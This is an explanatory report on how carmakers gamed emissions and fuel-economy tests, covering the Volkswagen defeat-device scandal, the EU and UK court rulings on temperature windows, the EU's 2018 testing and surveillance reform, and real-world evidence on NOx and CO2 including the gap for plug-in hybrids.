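In Reynaert and Sallee's model, gaming makes the ratings less informative, so some people buy the wrong car. But it also saves manufacturers the cost of meeting the standard honestly, and competition leads them to pass some of that saving on to buyers through lower prices. Reynaert and Sallee used fuel records from Dutch drivers to document a sharp rise in gaming, then simulated the car market with and without it. For a sizeable range of assumptions, the effect of distorted choices was about a tenth the size of the effect of lower prices.

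If every carmaker exaggerates its cars' ratings by a similar amount, the ranking of cars hardly changes and most people buy what they would have bought anyway. Gaming lowers prices by avoiding compliance costs, so without a strict standard to evade, buyers get the misleading ratings without the lower prices.

The simulations rest on assumptions about how buyers respond to prices and ratings, though the main result held over a wide range of them. But the finding that buyers benefit covers only their finances. The standard was meant to cut carbon dioxide, and gaming worked much like secretly relaxing it, which harmed everyone affected by climate change. Honest carmakers lose too. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest, so each firm is under more pressure to game. If buyers do benefit, regulators can't count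 on them to complain.

### What the authorities knew

There was a separate gap between laboratory and road emissions of nitrogen oxides, and the legal problem behind it was more serious. EU law banned defeat devices in cars but allowed exceptions, including to protect the engine, and left enforcement to the member states.

In 2011 the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre published road tests of 12 cars and vans, using portable equipment. The diesels built to Euro 5, then the newest standard, averaged about 0.62 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a limit of 0.18. In 2013 the Centre warned that a modern car's electronics could detect a laboratory test.

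After the American discovery, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which spent a year hearing evidence from carmakers, experts and officials. Its report found that the Commission and member states had known of the problem for more than a decade, according to EUbusiness' *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* (2017). The European Parliament's *Committee report tabled for plenary, single reading* (2017) records that most diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Technology to control the emissions was available when the EU adopted the Euro 5 limits, according to the inquiry's dossier on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, so carmakers could not argue that clean diesels were impossible.

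Neoklis Sylikiotis, who followed the inquiry for the left-wing group GUE/NGL, claimed that the authorities had known since 2013 that carmakers were using defeat devices. That overstates it, because the Joint Research Centre had described how a car could use such a device but had not found one that did. Its warning should still have prompted an investigation, but no European authority investigated before September 2015.

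The numerical limits applied to the laboratory test, so a car that polluted heavily on the road had not exceeded any limit that an authority could enforce. Officials therefore mostly treated the gap between laboratory and road emissions as a fault in the test, and from 2011 they worked slowly on an on-road replacement. That was a reasonable project, but it gave them an excuse not to ask why particular cars polluted so much. National authorities that investigated these cars would also have been investigating their own approvals, often of cars from their own industry, and the Commission had little power to test cars or punish anyone.

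Politics also contributed to the failure. Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner when the EU set the limits, told the inquiry that his main responsibility was keeping the car industry competitive and that he had relied on experts for the drafting, according to EUbusiness. In *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, the campaign group Transport & Environment blamed national regulators for 29 million dirty diesel cars and vans on Europe's roads.

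### The re-tests of 2015 and 2016

Once the scandal broke, national governments found the excess emissions within months. Britain tested 37 popular diesels on the road. The Euro 5 cars averaged 1.135 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the newer Euro 6 cars averaged 0.5, both more than six times their limits. France tested 86 vehicles, found many with high emissions and passed several manufacturers' files to its anti-fraud office. Germany tested 53 models, and several German brands then agreed to recall about 630,000 cars.

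Britain and Germany found that many cars turned down their emission controls in cold weather, though neither reported another manufacturer using software quite like Volkswagen's. Diesel engines limit nitrogen oxides partly by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which cools combustion. Software known as a temperature window reduces this recirculation when the air outside is too cold or too hot. A control that works fully only above 15°C will work fully in a laboratory kept at 20°C to 30°C, but poorly for much of the year in Germany, where the average temperature is around 10°C.

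Manufacturers answered that cold exhaust leaves deposits that can damage the engine, and that the law allows exceptions to protect the engine. An authority that had never asked about temperature windows before approving a car could not easily dispute this.

### The courts in Luxembourg and Germany

In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, held that protecting the engine from wear and clogging did not justify a defeat device, and that only a sudden risk that made driving dangerous could. In 2022 it ruled on software that allowed full exhaust gas recirculation only between 15°C and 33°C. Software that permits higher emissions for most of the year is unlawful in principle, as dpa-AFX's *OVG* (2025) summarises the ruling, and a temperature window meant to protect the engine is allowed only if no other solution can avert the danger.

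In 2016 the German approval authority, the KBA, cleared a software update to replace the cheating software in older Volkswagen cars. An environmental group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, sued, and in 2023 an administrative court in Schleswig ruled the clearance for one Golf model unlawful. In January 2024 the court ruled the same way on the KBA's approvals for 62 more of the Volkswagen group's older models, according to electrive's *Diesel scandal* (2024). Volkswagen called that ruling wrong, and the KBA told Bloomberg (2024) that it had cleared the software only after ordering changes.

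In September 2025, nine years after the scandal's first repairs, the appeal court upheld the Golf verdict. It found two unlawful defeat devices in the update and told the KBA to make Volkswagen bring the cars into line with the law. Because the KBA was defending its own decision, it had argued alongside Volkswagen that the window protected the engine against immediate dangers. Both could still try to take the case to Germany's highest administrative court.

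Approval does not, however, protect the manufacturer from its customers' claims. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025), approval doesn't necessarily mean that the authority confirmed the manufacturer's view that a device was legal. National courts may limit compensation to 15% of the purchase price (€4,500 on a €30,000 car) if that is adequate for the loss.

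German courts have reached different conclusions. In October 2025, the regional court in Passau (LG Passau, 2025) dismissed a buyer's claim because it had been defensible to read the law as allowing temperature windows. It added that a manufacturer was not even negligent if the KBA had examined the cars and raised no objection. The ruling restores some of the protection that the Luxembourg court had refused manufacturers, at least where a claim depends on fault.

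Outsiders are still struggling to see what the KBA approved. Deutsche Umwelthilfe has demanded the KBA's recall and clearance decisions for more than 120 models. On 27 November 2026 the Schleswig court rejected Mercedes's lawsuit to prevent disclosure, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*.

### A narrower reading in London

Britain inherited the same ban but is no longer bound by new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2026 the High Court in London decided the main legal questions in claims by about 1.6 million people, using 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the manufacturers argued that their cars were nothing like Volkswagen's and that emission controls may legitimately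 work differently in different conditions.

Manufacturers mostly won in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The court held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Showing that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), counted three vehicles with prohibited devices, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

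The definition of a defeat device mattered a great deal, but the claimants had other difficulties too. On a broader reading, the High Court would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Some of the software operated only outside normal driving conditions. In other cases the claimants had not proved that the software made the emission controls less effective, and the judge found none of the methods for isolating the effect of one setting entirely satisfactory. By then the cars were between nine and 14 years old. An approval authority could have demanded an explanation of each setting before the first car was sold.

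The ruling may still be overturned. The judge refused permission to appeal in October 2026 (*UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, Claims Journal, 2026), but the claimants' lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal directly (*Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, Leigh Day, 2026). For now, a temperature window that would probably be illegal in France or Germany can be legal in Britain, even in a car from the same factory with the same European approval.

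## What testing powers did the European Union add after the Volkswagen scandal?

The European Union kept type approval after the scandal but gave public authorities more power to check the results. National authorities must now test a minimum number of vehicles on the market each year. The European Commission can test vehicles itself, start a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Commission proposed the reform in 2016, the EU adopted it in May 2018, and it took effect on 1 September 2020, five years after Volkswagen's engineers confessed.

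Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a carmaker still applies to one country's authority, and the other countries must accept the model once it is approved. But those countries no longer depend on the authority that approved a car to find its own mistakes. In a dispute like the one over the Fiat 500X, the Commission could now test the car itself.

The regulation also forbids manufacturers from designing any part of a vehicle to behave differently in a test if that means it breaks the rules in normal use. The older ban on defeat devices covered only emission controls, while this one would also cover a braking system that recognised a brake test.

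### Minimum checks in each country

Germany registers roughly 2.8 million new cars a year, so at one test for every 40,000 new registrations, it must run about 70 tests. At least 20% of these, or about 14, must be emissions tests comparable to the ones used for approval.

Countries with up to 200,000 registrations must carry out at least five tests a year. The emissions quota applies only to authorities that carry out more than five, so a small country can comply without measuring any exhaust emissions. It can also ask another country to do its tests, or pay the Commission to do the emissions tests. That is sensible, because an emissions laboratory would be too expensive for so few cars.

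The EU registers very roughly 12 million motor vehicles a year, so the combined minimum is about 300 tests, some 60 of them for emissions. NHTSA ran 118 vehicle tests in the year to March 2025, so Europe's minimum is fairly ambitious by American standards, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

Even so, 14 emissions tests cover few of the vehicle types in a large market. The regulation calls for "statistically relevant samples", and an authority that tests three cars of each type, to rule out a fault in a single car, can cover only four types. The choice of vehicles therefore matters a lot. Authorities must consider the risk that a vehicle breaks the rules, substantiated complaints, and information from other countries.

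Members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to approve each country's testing programme, partly to stop several countries from testing the same cars, according to EUbusiness. The final law only requires countries to submit their plans to a joint forum by 1 March each year.

The authorities' access to software and algorithms could raise d in the deterrence condition for a device that no standard test would detect. But the authority needs engineers who can find the relevant lines among thousands of engine settings, and the regulation can't supply those engineers.

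The regulation also requires each country to separate the officials who approve vehicles from those who check them later. Both groups may work in the same organisation if it manages them independently. Germany's KBA does both jobs, so one part of it may have to report that another part approved an illegal car.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 9 of the regulation, *Compliance verification by the Commission*, requires the Commission to test vehicles in the laboratory and on the road. The Commission can ask a manufacturer to supply new production cars, for fair compensation, or use registered cars if their keepers agree. Used cars are better for catching a cheat because the manufacturer doesn't handle them before the test and may not learn about it. But before testing a car, the Commission must notify the country that approved it, which creates some risk of a leak.

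Manufacturers must give the Commission, free of charge, the settings it needs to reproduce the approval test. If the authorities can't reproduce the information a manufacturer supplied, the vehicle counts as non-compliant. This should help with errors like Hyundai and Kia's, because an authority can measure a car's road load for itself.

Universities, environmental groups and other outsiders can also obtain the settings if they have a legitimate interest and suitable facilities. The Commission must consider published results from recognised third parties and data from roadside sensors that measure emissions from passing traffic. In the Volkswagen case, both kinds of evidence existed before any regulator acted.

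However, only tests by the authorities or the Commission, or on their behalf, count when deciding whether a vehicle complies. An outsider's result can only prompt an investigation. The restriction protects manufacturers from badly run tests, but it also means a study like West Virginia University's still depends on an official willing to follow it up.

The law requires the Commission to publish its findings, name the manufacturer and describe any breach. If the Commission finds that a vehicle doesn't comply, or that an authority approved the vehicle on the basis of incorrect data, it must start the procedure for corrective measures.

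### Who checks the approval authorities?

Once every five years, the Commission must assess each authority that grants EU approvals. Its inspectors review the authority's procedures and a random sample of its approvals, so the authority can't just show them its best files. But the Commission has to announce the date and the inspectors' names in advance, and the visit normally lasts no more than two days. That is enough time to find missing paperwork, but probably not to judge whether the authority was right to accept a manufacturer's reasons for turning down its emission controls. An authority that does well in its first assessment may be assessed less often after that.

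National authorities also meet in a forum chaired by the Commission, where they compare test results and discuss how to interpret the rules. If they can't reach a consensus, a simple majority of countries can issue an opinion or recommendation. The forum could embarrass a country that interprets a rule more leniently than the others, but its role is advisory.

The technical services face stricter supervision too. If a service lacks accreditation, the Commission and officials from at least two other countries must help assess it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018). The services also gained the right and duty to inspect factories without notice, and they risk penalties if they falsify results.

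The reform did much less about who pays the technical services, the laboratories that test cars for approval. The Commission's 2016 proposal tried to stop carmakers from paying them directly. MEPs also wanted a change, and one option in their amendments was for each country to fund testing through fees on the carmakers that applied for approval there. Carmakers would still have borne the cost, but they would no longer have directly paid the laboratories that could fail their cars.

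National governments were less keen. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in a press release, *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*, that the position ministers agreed in 2017 allowed the existing conflicts of interest to continue. The final law appears to have left direct payment in place, since the Parliament's summary describes new assessments, inspections and penalties for technical services, but no new way of paying those services.

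So the EU mostly left the original tester's incentives alone and added other testers to check its work. This could still make a technical service less lenient, but only if the Commission repeats tests at a different laboratory often enough for the service to worry about it.

### Recalls and fines

Manufacturers must immediately fix, withdraw or recall vehicles that don't comply, and tell the authority that approved them. Owners don't pay for the repairs. If a national authority finds a serious risk, it can demand action and must inform the Commission and the other EU countries. According to a briefing paper by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's auditor, the Commission can now also suspend or withdraw an approval.

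The fine can reach €30,000 per vehicle, so a manufacturer that sold 100,000 illegal cars could owe €3 billion. Suppose it saved €300 per car, or €30 million in total, by fitting a cheaper emission control. If it had a 5% chance of being checked (p = 0.05) and a check would detect the problem 90% of the time (d = 0.9), the penalty needed to deter it would be €30 million ÷ 0.045, or about €667 million. That is about €6,700 per car, less than a quarter of the maximum and close to the $7,300 per vehicle that Volkswagen paid in American penalties.

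The legal maximum is therefore high enough, but a manufacturer will care more about the fine it expects. If it expects €1,000 per car, the same violation is profitable. It is unclear whether the Commission has imposed any fine under this power. The American paper mills described earlier cut their pollution after regulators fined a neighbour, and a high maximum may not have the same effect if fines are never imposed.

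### What the Commission's tests have found

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, began trial testing before the law took effect. It tested 15 vehicles in a pilot study (Clairotte, Valverde Morales and colleagues, 2018, *Contribution to the EU market surveillance*) and another 19 during 2018, in the laboratory and on the road (Joint Research Centre, *Contribution to the EU market surveillance*). It used both rounds to try out the Commission's guidance for judging whether a car complies, and in the second it used that guidance to look for defeat devices.

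The first official round of testing ran from 2020 to 2021, and the Joint Research Centre published its measurements as a dataset, *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2022). The centre was also building new emissions laboratories for this work and expected them to be ready in the first half of 2021, according to European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe*.

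During the 2022 round, the Joint Research Centre found that it couldn't check some requirements with the approval tests. Its *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2023) proposes special procedures for these requirements, which the centre expected to revise with experience. Finding such gaps is a useful by-product of putting a different organisation in charge of the re-tests, because an authority that only runs the approval tests might not notice what they leave out.

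The next report, the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024), covers 2023 and looks back to 2020.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard laboratory test | No violations in 2023 |
| Standard on-road test | No violations in 2023 |
| Cold laboratory test, at −7°C | No violations in 2023 |
| Evaporating fuel, first tested in 2022 and 2023 | No violations in official tests, but pilot tests suggested some risk of them |
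| Durability of emission controls | One vehicle failed |
| Driving outside the standard conditions | High carbon monoxide from some gasoline cars and fairly high nitrogen oxides from one diesel at high altitude |

The durability failure should have led the Commission to start the corrective procedure.

The Joint Research Centre also checks vehicle safety. Its *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* (2022) covers the centre's compliance tests and safety research from February 2019 to December 2021.

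### Do few failures mean that cars comply?

The 2023 results are encouraging up to a point. Cars passed an on-road test as well as the laboratory cycles, and a device that detects the laboratory's rollers won't help a car pass on a public road. The Commission also has less reason than a technical service to be lenient, because it doesn't sell approvals.

But testing a few dozen cars can't rule out a fairly common problem. If 14% of all models were illegal and the Commission tested 20 models chosen at random, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of finding no violations. A programme that picks suspicious models should do better, if the suspicions are well founded.

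The tests outside the standard conditions are more revealing. The high carbon monoxide came from software that feeds extra fuel to the engine under heavy load, which manufacturers claim is needed to protect some engines and exhaust systems. In the diesel, the software switched off exhaust gas recirculation, which temperature windows also reduce in cold weather. The centre attributed all the high emissions it observed to strategies that national authorities had checked and approved "in principle".

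So the Commission measured high emissions but recorded no violation, because a national authority had already accepted the explanation. This is better than before 2015, when authorities often hadn't asked for an explanation. But German courts have since ruled that the KBA was wrong to clear Volkswagen's software updates, so approval is weak evidence that a strategy is legal.

I think the low failure rate mostly shows that new cars pass the standard tests, and is much weaker evidence that authorities are strict about the exceptions. The Commission could check how strict they are by picking approved strategies at random, asking for the engineering evidence behind each and publishing how many the evidence justifies. The regulation already gives it the right to the data, and the audits of approval authorities would be well suited to this check.

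### Are countries doing their share?

It is unclear how many checks national authorities have made. Each country must report its findings every two years, and the Commission must publish a summary. Countries also had to tell the Commission by 1 September 2025 how they had applied the approval and surveillance procedures, so that it could evaluate the whole system by 1 September 2026.

Peter Teffer, a journalist at the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for these submissions in May 2026. Only three of the 27 member states had sent one, according to Teffer (2026), and two of those, Finland and Latvia, have small car markets. An evaluation based on three submissions could show very little about how the system works in most of Europe. The other states may still have run tests, and the Commission may learn about tests through the forum.

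EU auditors found equally large differences in how approval authorities supervised manufacturers' carbon dioxide tests. The authorities are supposed to attend some of these tests in person. In 2020 and 2021, German officials witnessed 79, Italian officials two and Dutch officials none, according to the European Business Review. The pandemic may explain some of the absences, although German officials worked through it too. The auditors concluded that low attendance in Italy and the Netherlands limited the assurance that manufacturers' declared figures were correct.

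Approval authorities carried out these checks, so they don't count towards a country's minimum. But they show that countries can do very different amounts of work under the same EU legal duty. A manufacturer can still choose where to apply for approval, and it presumably knows which authorities carry out checks.

How authorities treat older cars also shows whether they use their powers. In June 2023, nearly three years after the reform took effect, the ICCT, a research group, was still urging national authorities to investigate the diesels that had prompted it. Its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) warned that these cars, built to the Euro 5 and early Euro 6 standards, still had high nitrogen oxide emissions on the road. The ICCT reminded the authorities that their duties include checking vehicles on the road for illegal defeat devices, and that the Court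 of Justice had narrowed the permitted exceptions.

### Would the automotive omnibus weaken the tests?

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed the "automotive omnibus", a package of amendments meant to reduce the cost of vehicle regulation. It would remove some low-temperature laboratory tests from Euro 7, the EU's next set of pollutant limits (Ragonnaud and Wainstain, 2026, *EU automotive omnibus*). This seems odd, because the scandal showed that many diesels turned down their emission controls in the cold.

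That test wouldn't have caught those diesels, because it applies only to gasoline vehicles and measures carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not nitrogen oxides. *Omnibus IX* (2026), a set of European Commission slides for national officials, says the on-road test already covers temperatures from −7°C to 38°C, every kind of combustion engine and all the regulated pollutants. The Commission expects carmakers to save €155 million to €275 million a year and to change almost nothing about their engines.

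It also considered keeping the laboratory test and restoring separate cold-weather limits, set at 15 to 18 times the basic Euro 7 limits. Under the option it chose, hydrocarbon emissions on the road may exceed the normal limit by up to 60% between 0°C and −7°C. The replacement is therefore stricter and broader on paper.

I worry that testers would rarely run the on-road test in the cold. A laboratory can produce −7°C on any day of the year, but an on-road test depends on the weather. A car could pass on a mild day in May without anyone learning how it performs in freezing weather. The Commission's argument is sound if authorities or manufacturers have to test a reasonable share of models in freezing weather, but it is much weaker if they are only allowed to do so.

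Another amendment would reduce the testing of heavy-duty engines. The current Euro 7 rules might require manufacturers to run an on-road test in every type of vehicle that uses an engine. The omnibus would instead require tests for each broader vehicle category, and the Commission describes later checks on randomly selected vehicles as a "safety net". The change would make checks after sale more important, but few countries have reported how they carry out this surveillance.

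The proposal would also amend Regulation 2018/858, mainly to create a category of small electric cars and bring technical requirements closer to international standards. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*, mentions no cut to the Commission's powers to test, recall or fine. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save €706 million a year.

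In June 2026 the member states had not agreed a negotiating position and were strongly divided over the small-car category, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus simplification legislative packages* (2026). Three parliamentary committees backed an amended text on 4 November by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. The text would also delay Euro 7 for heavy-duty vehicles by 18 months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). The full Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026, so the cold laboratory test remains in the Euro 7 rules for now.

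## Did European cars become cleaner on the road, and which reform was responsible?

New diesel cars in Europe emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than those sold before 2017. Carbon dioxide emissions on the road have fallen much less. Among new cars with a combustion engine, average official carbon dioxide emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 1%. The EU changed how it tests for both pollutants in September 2017, but it set an on-road limit only for nitrogen oxides.

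### Two new tests

The European Commission had been working on an on-road test since 2007, according to the Joint Research Centre. The test route must include urban roads, rural roads and motorways. Each trip is a little different, so software can't recognise it by matching a fixed sequence of speeds. A trip counts only if the temperature, altitude and driving style stay within set bounds.

Because portable instruments are less exact than a laboratory and traffic is unpredictable, the EU lets a car on the road emit up to a set multiple of the laboratory limit, called the conformity factor. According to the ICCT (2016), new diesel types had to take the on-road test from January 2016, but only for monitoring. New models had to meet a factor of 2.1 from September 2017, and the EU planned to tighten it to 1.5 in January 2020. With a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, those factors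 allow 168 and 120. Both allowances were generous, but they were well below the average of 500 for the Euro 6 diesels that Britain tested in 2016.

For carbon dioxide and fuel use, the EU introduced a new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. It resembles ordinary driving more closely than the old cycle did, but the car is still tested on rollers and the carmaker still knows the test in advance.

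Since 2021 new cars have also needed a built-in meter that records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance driven. Carmakers and garages read the meters, and the European Environment Agency publishes the results.

### Nitrogen oxides at the roadside

Much of the evidence on nitrogen oxides comes from remote sensing. An instrument shines a beam across or down onto the road and measures how much light a passing car's exhaust absorbs, while a camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the model and emission stage. Each reading captures less than a second of driving, but a single site can measure thousands of cars. The car's software can't detect the measurement, so a defeat device can't lower emissions in response to it.

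IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* pooled more than 200,000 readings of diesel cars from Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, taken between 2011 and 2017. The readings agreed well on average with measurements from portable equipment, and they provide a baseline for cars that came before the on-road test.

*Detected or not?* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) has the largest recent set, with 359,502 readings of passenger cars of all fuel types in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023.

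| Emission stage | Laboratory limit | On-road limit for approval | Measured on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 mg/km | None | 5 to 6 times the laboratory limit |
| Early Euro 6 | 80 mg/km | None | About 5 times the laboratory limit |
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 80 mg/km | 168 mg/km | Often too low for roadside instruments to measure |
| Euro 6d | 80 mg/km | 120 mg/km, as planned in 2016 | Often too low for roadside instruments to measure |

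Yang and colleagues estimated the instruments' detection limit from readings of electric cars and petrol hybrids. These cars should emit almost no nitrogen oxides, so any spread in their readings around zero is mostly instrument noise. They set the limit at three times the noise, which came to between 1.05 and 3.78 grams per kilogram of fuel, depending on the campaign. In Milan, the typical reading for the newest diesels was 0.1 grams per kilogram, below even the lowest of these limits.

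A diesel car that burns about 54 grams of fuel per kilometre would have to emit roughly 57 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre to reach the detection limit in Milan, and roughly 200 in Krakow. A car in Krakow could therefore emit twice the legal laboratory limit and still be below the detection limit. Averaging thousands of cars gives a much more precise figure than any single reading, but a result below the detection limit doesn't mean that every car complies.

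The typical value is also the most common reading, not the mean, so it would hardly change if 5% of the cars had broken emission controls, even though those cars might produce most of the pollution. In one Swiss campaign, the readings of the newest diesels varied more than three times as much as the noise did, so some of those cars were probably emitting a measurable amount.

Even with these caveats, the improvement is very large. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), which draws on European roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023, concludes that new diesels emit almost as little as gasoline cars.

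### Carbon dioxide under the new cycle

Fuel meters provide much better evidence of cars' carbon dioxide emissions than the volunteers' logbooks that researchers used to rely on. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed meter data from 7.8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

| Year of registration | Gap for conventional cars and ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
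|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure. The sample covers about 42% of the cars with combustion engines registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, so the last row is less certain.

The new cycle clearly made official figures more realistic. On the German website where drivers log their fill-ups, the gap peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016, the last full year before the new cycle. For cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the same website gives 11% to 12%. (The meters show a larger gap, probably because the website has few company cars.)

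Both sources show the gap rising again, but a rise of one percentage point in two years is weak evidence that makers of conventional cars are gaming the test again, since changes in who buys which cars could also explain it. An 18% gap does not prove gaming either, because no single test cycle can represent every driver's speed, load and weather. A stable gap would do little harm, because the EU could allow for it when setting targets.

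Across all new cars, including electric ones, official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real-world emissions fell by only 15%. Nearly all of the real-world reduction came from battery electric cars. Among the remaining cars, plug-in hybrids accounted for part of the official reduction.

### Why plug-in hybrids have the largest gap

A plug-in hybrid can run on its engine or on a battery charged from the mains, so its official emissions depend on the share of electric driving the regulator assumes, called the utility factor. According to Transport & Environment, the official figures for 2021 to 2023 were based on an assumed 84%, while the meters recorded 27%. The engine also often runs in electric mode because the motor isn't powerful enough by itself, so the cars emit an average of 68 grams per kilometre in that mode.

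Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre when running on its engine. If the official calculation assumes that 84% of its distance is driven in electric mode, and counts that driving as zero emissions, the car's official figure is about 26 grams per kilometre. If drivers actually use electric mode for only 27% of the distance, and the car emits 68 grams per kilometre in that mode, its real average is about 135.

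Plug-in hybrids emit less on the road than ordinary cars, but the difference is much smaller than the official figures imply. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that those registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against an official 28. For those registered in 2024, the real figure rose to 145 while the official one fell to 24. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but it took these figures from the European Environment Agency's meter data, which covered 220,000 plug-in hybrids for 2024. A separate study of 7.7 million cars, *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), estimates 131 grams for petrol plug-in hybrids and 150 for diesel ones, compared with 166 for ordinary petrol cars.

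This counts as gaming under the definition used here even if every carmaker measures honestly, because the official result improves without a matching improvement on the road. Carmakers also profit from it. Conventional cars registered in 2024 averaged 169 grams per kilometre on the road, which would be about 142 in official tests if the gap was still 19%. A carmaker that replaces one in ten of these cars with an average plug-in hybrid lowers its official fleet average by about 12 grams and its average on the road by 2.4.

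Regulators can correct this by changing the assumed share of electric driving. They adjusted it in 2025 and had scheduled a larger correction for 29 November 2026. On 28 November the Commission proposed postponing that correction until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The EU has not yet adopted the proposal. The Commission says it will regularly update the assumed share from 2030, using data from real driving.

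Better measurement has therefore revealed the gap between official and real-world figures without closing it. The EU can find out within a year or two that an official figure is wrong by a factor of six, but carmakers' targets still depend on that figure.

### Did the on-road test cause the fall in nitrogen oxides?

The on-road test coincided with a scandal, huge American fines, new surveillance powers, court rulings, better exhaust treatment and a collapse in diesel sales. No experiment separated their effects, but it is possible to narrow down the explanations.

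Lower limits alone don't explain the fall in emissions. Early Euro 6 and Euro 6d diesels faced the same laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, yet the later cars were far cleaner when measured on the same roads with the same instruments. The comparison isn't perfect, because the early Euro 6 cars were older when researchers measured them. TU Dresden also points out that before the on-road test was introduced, real emissions from new generations of diesels had risen for a long time while the limits got tighter.

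The surveillance powers and the European court rulings probably came too late to be the main cause. The powers took effect in September 2020, and the Court of Justice issued its two main rulings on defeat devices in 2020 and 2022. But TNO (2020), a Dutch research organisation, had already found lower emissions from the first diesels approved under the on-road test, using roadside data from Flanders that included motorways. Carmakers had designed those cars years earlier. They may have expected tougher enforcement, since the EU adopted the surveillance law in 2018, but the on-road limit was more pressing because they had to meet it to get a new model approved.

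Falling diesel sales can reduce total pollution without making any individual diesel cleaner. Wilson, Farren and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise*, separated the two effects for Britain. They used 604,435 roadside measurements from 77 sites between 2012 and 2022 to reconstruct three decades of emissions, then calculated what emissions would have been if diesel sales had not collapsed after the scandal. Diesel's share of new cars fell from 48.3% in 2015 to 7.7% in 2022, but this saved only 41,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, compared with the 721,000 tonnes that the earlier diesel boom had added. The saving was small because the diesels that people stopped buying would have been fairly clean.

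The fall in sales might still have made the average diesel look cleaner if carmakers dropped the models that were hardest to clean up. Tracking the same models across the change in rules would show how much this matters.

The on-road test worked partly by getting carmakers to use new technology, so the technology isn't really a rival explanation. Diesels got cleaner through the same kinds of traps and urea systems that Volkswagen had fitted to the American cars it rigged to pass emissions tests. Carmakers had to install this equipment more widely and keep it working outside the laboratory. Wilson and colleagues say the on-road test greatly sped up its adoption, but they state this as background and don't test it in their calculations.

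Comparing countries doesn't help much in identifying which reform was responsible. An approval from one EU country is valid in all of them, so researchers can infer little about which authority approved a car from where they measured it. Newer diesels were cleaner in Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic alike, but this is only weak evidence that national enforcement made little difference.

Carbon dioxide is a useful comparison because the cars, manufacturers and approval authorities are the same. If the scandal had simply made carmakers more honest or authorities stricter, the carbon dioxide gap should have kept shrinking too. Instead it dropped once, when the laboratory cycle changed, and then began to grow, slowly overall but quickly for plug-in hybrids.

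The comparison between nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide has limits. Carmakers could cut nitrogen oxides by adding known equipment, whereas cutting carbon dioxide requires a car that burns less fuel. Carbon dioxide rules also apply to the average across the cars a company sells, not to each car. Because the lawsuits over defeat devices were mainly about nitrogen oxides, the comparison is better evidence against a general change of attitude than against fear of the courts.

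The on-road test is still the most likely main cause. It raised d in the deterrence condition for every new model at once, because a model whose software controlled emissions only on rollers would now fail before the first car was sold. The scandal probably helped too. The Commission was already developing the test, but the publicity likely sped up its introduction, and the threat of further fines gave carmakers a reason not to look for ways around it.

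### What the on-road test can miss

A carmaker can still design cars that emit more outside the test's conditions. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre measured high emissions at high altitude and under heavy engine load, caused by software that national authorities had approved. The effect of cold weather is harder to judge. The newest diesels looked clean in Krakow at a median temperature of 5.7°C, but that campaign had the least sensitive measurements.

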